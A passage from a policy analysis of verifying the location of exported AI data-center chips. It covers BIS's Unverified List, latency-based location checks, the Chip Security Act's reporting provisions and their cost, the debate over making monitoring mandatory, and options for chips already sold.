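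If the company refuses every check, or its government won't allow one, BIS can add the company to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS couldn't confirm because it could not complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. BIS can list a company without showing that it diverted anything, for example because the company couldn't account for goods it received or wasn't at its stated address.

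The penalties for a listed company are moderate. Exporters can't use license exceptions to supply it, and when a sale needs no license, they must first get a signed statement from the company about how it will use the goods and whether it will cooperate with checks. The company can get off the list by passing a check.

In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for cases where a foreign government prevents it from checking a company. If the government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass after the listing without a check, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List, where restrictions are much tighter and BIS often refuses licenses.

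The list is a useful precedent for missing chip reports because it lets BIS penalize a failure to verify without treating that failure as proof of diversion. The listing process also starts with a request from BIS. Ignoring Nvidia's invitation to install a program isn't the same as failing a government check, so an officer who wants to list an operator that hasn't reported has to request a check first and give the operator a fair chance to pass.

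The penalty can also fall on an honest company, which could end up on the list because its country blocks American inspectors. A signed reply or a returned chip might help such a company make its case, and BIS could say in advance whether it would accept either one in place of a visit.

### Who would do the checking

BIS could not follow this sequence for many companies at once. In April, Bloomberg described staffing shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the agency, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

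So authorities have to rely mostly on the cheap steps. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that a latency-based location check would cost under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling rates. Feldgoise told Tavenner that there was no scenario in which physical inspections found more diverted chips per dollar than latency checks.

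That is a strong result, but it depends on the scenarios, and inspections can do things that latency checks can't, such as find chips that nobody enrolled. CSET itself concludes that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. It sees their main value as making smuggling more expensive and generating leads, which somebody still has to follow up.

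### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make chip verification a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, its House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the annual defense bill.

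Under that text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days after enactment to report on which methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. By then, any advanced data center chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". The term covers much more than software:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
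- regular confirmation that all chips are accounted for, by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of them or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- latency-based location checks;
- other methods that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and end user, and require companies to supply the information. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a change to the hardware, and it exempts chips in the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

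Commerce could leave out the most important provision for missing reports. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A company would then have to report an unexplained lapse, whatever its cause. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which required the final rule to include this duty. The June text also limits the basic requirement to whatever Commerce recommends in its report, whereas the March version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

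An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licensees to report credible information that a chip was anywhere other than the place on its license, or with a different user. The June 2026 text covers diversion to countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. If the Johor company moved 200 servers to Jakarta without permission, the 2025 draft would have required a report, but the June 2026 text probably would not.

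The Act had not become law by December 5, 2026. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill would include the Act and two other chip export bills, but that the Senate bill's fate was still uncertain. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott had backed the chip measures for the first time. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that Bloomberg expected the text within days.

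Both chambers would still have to pass that text, and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. A compliance officer should wait for the final wording before planning around these terms, especially the reporting duty. If the June deadlines stay in the bill and it becomes law at the end of December, the requirement would take effect by the end of 2027.

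### The dispute over a mandate

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's own representatives disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

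Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds makes Foster's account more credible. Location checks now look feasible on recent chips, but it is fair to call them untested, because Nvidia has not published results from a latency-based check running on a large number of customers' machines. The bill is flexible enough that an operator could use audits while the software matures.

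Nvidia has also argued that location checks aren't foolproof. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that someone could deceive a check that runs only in software or firmware. But it argues that a smuggler supplying a big data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips, which makes even an imperfect check a cheap deterrent. This is persuasive for large schemes but less so for a broker who sells 50 servers and lets them stop reporting, which requires no faking. To deal with that broker, the bill needs the reporting duty that the June text leaves to Commerce.

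Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects instead that a chip's location reveals little about the threat it poses, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a Chinese one. That is true, and a location mandate would do almost nothing about remote access, which the November 2026 rule addresses. But chips in China are also a problem, and for those chips location is the relevant fact.

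CSIS also asks whether mandatory mechanisms would preserve global confidence in American technology. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Supporters answer that the measures are not a new Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a built-in way to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

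That reassurance doesn't fit the June text well, because Commerce could keep its own record of where each chip is and who uses it, and a company might have to report a chip merely because a check failed. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is still wrong, since location checks don't read anyone's data. But a foreign ministry that rents chips in Jakarta would have reason to ask what information BIS will hold, and supporters would do better to answer it directly.

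Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could fix this by including short-notice visits in its rule.

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The office also expects private costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold for a costly federal mandate. That estimate excludes the cost of anything a company must do to get or keep an export license, because the office doesn't count license conditions as mandates. Most of the cost of monitoring chips abroad could therefore be excluded.

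Ten new employees may also be too few. Suppose the reporting duty covers a million chips, and each month 1% of them fail a check for innocent reasons and have still not responded when the time allowed for repairs ends. BIS would receive 10,000 reports a month, or 50 per employee per working day. If a longer repair period cut that share to 0.05%, each employee would get two or three a day. The length of the repair period could matter more to enforcement than the choice of technology, but a longer period gives a diverter more time before BIS receives a report.

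### Optional, conditional or compulsory

| Option | Coverage | False suspicion | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Low, and the operator picks the chips | Low, as long as officials don't read much into non-enrollment | Covered only if operators volunteer |
| Condition of sale | High among the supplier's own customers | Falls on honest buyers who leave because of local law or a strict customer | The supplier can ask for old chips to report before it ships new ones |
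| Condition of a license | Every chip on the license | Low, if the license lists exceptions and repair times | BIS can ask applicants to account for their existing chips |
| Required by law | Most legal exports, including resales | High at first, unless the rule filters out ordinary failures | Mostly outside the June text until someone transfers or re-exports them |

While monitoring is voluntary, an officer has to prove diversion, and a missing report is weak evidence of it. If a license or statute requires a chip to report, the failure to report can itself be a violation, and BIS can act on it without knowing where the chip is. The officer should still treat failure to report and smuggling as separate accusations, because a company can break a reporting condition through carelessness without smuggling anything.

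For the next year, license conditions look like the best of these options in the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out. BIS can impose them now, tailor them to a site with no outside connection, and set a repair period. They don't reach buyers who get their chips from a reseller that ignores the rules, or companies that need no license. A statute would reach more of those companies. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method during a testing period, then making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale. Under its proposal, an independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, which would also reduce the reliance on Nvidia.

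Chips that operators already own are the hardest to bring under a requirement. A Hopper that has been in Johor since 2024 would need no mechanism under the June text as long as its location and owner stay the same. A lawful sale to another Malaysian company could trigger the requirement, but a smuggler would not report the sale. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. BIS would then at least have someone to ask when a chip on an old purchase list turns up somewhere else.
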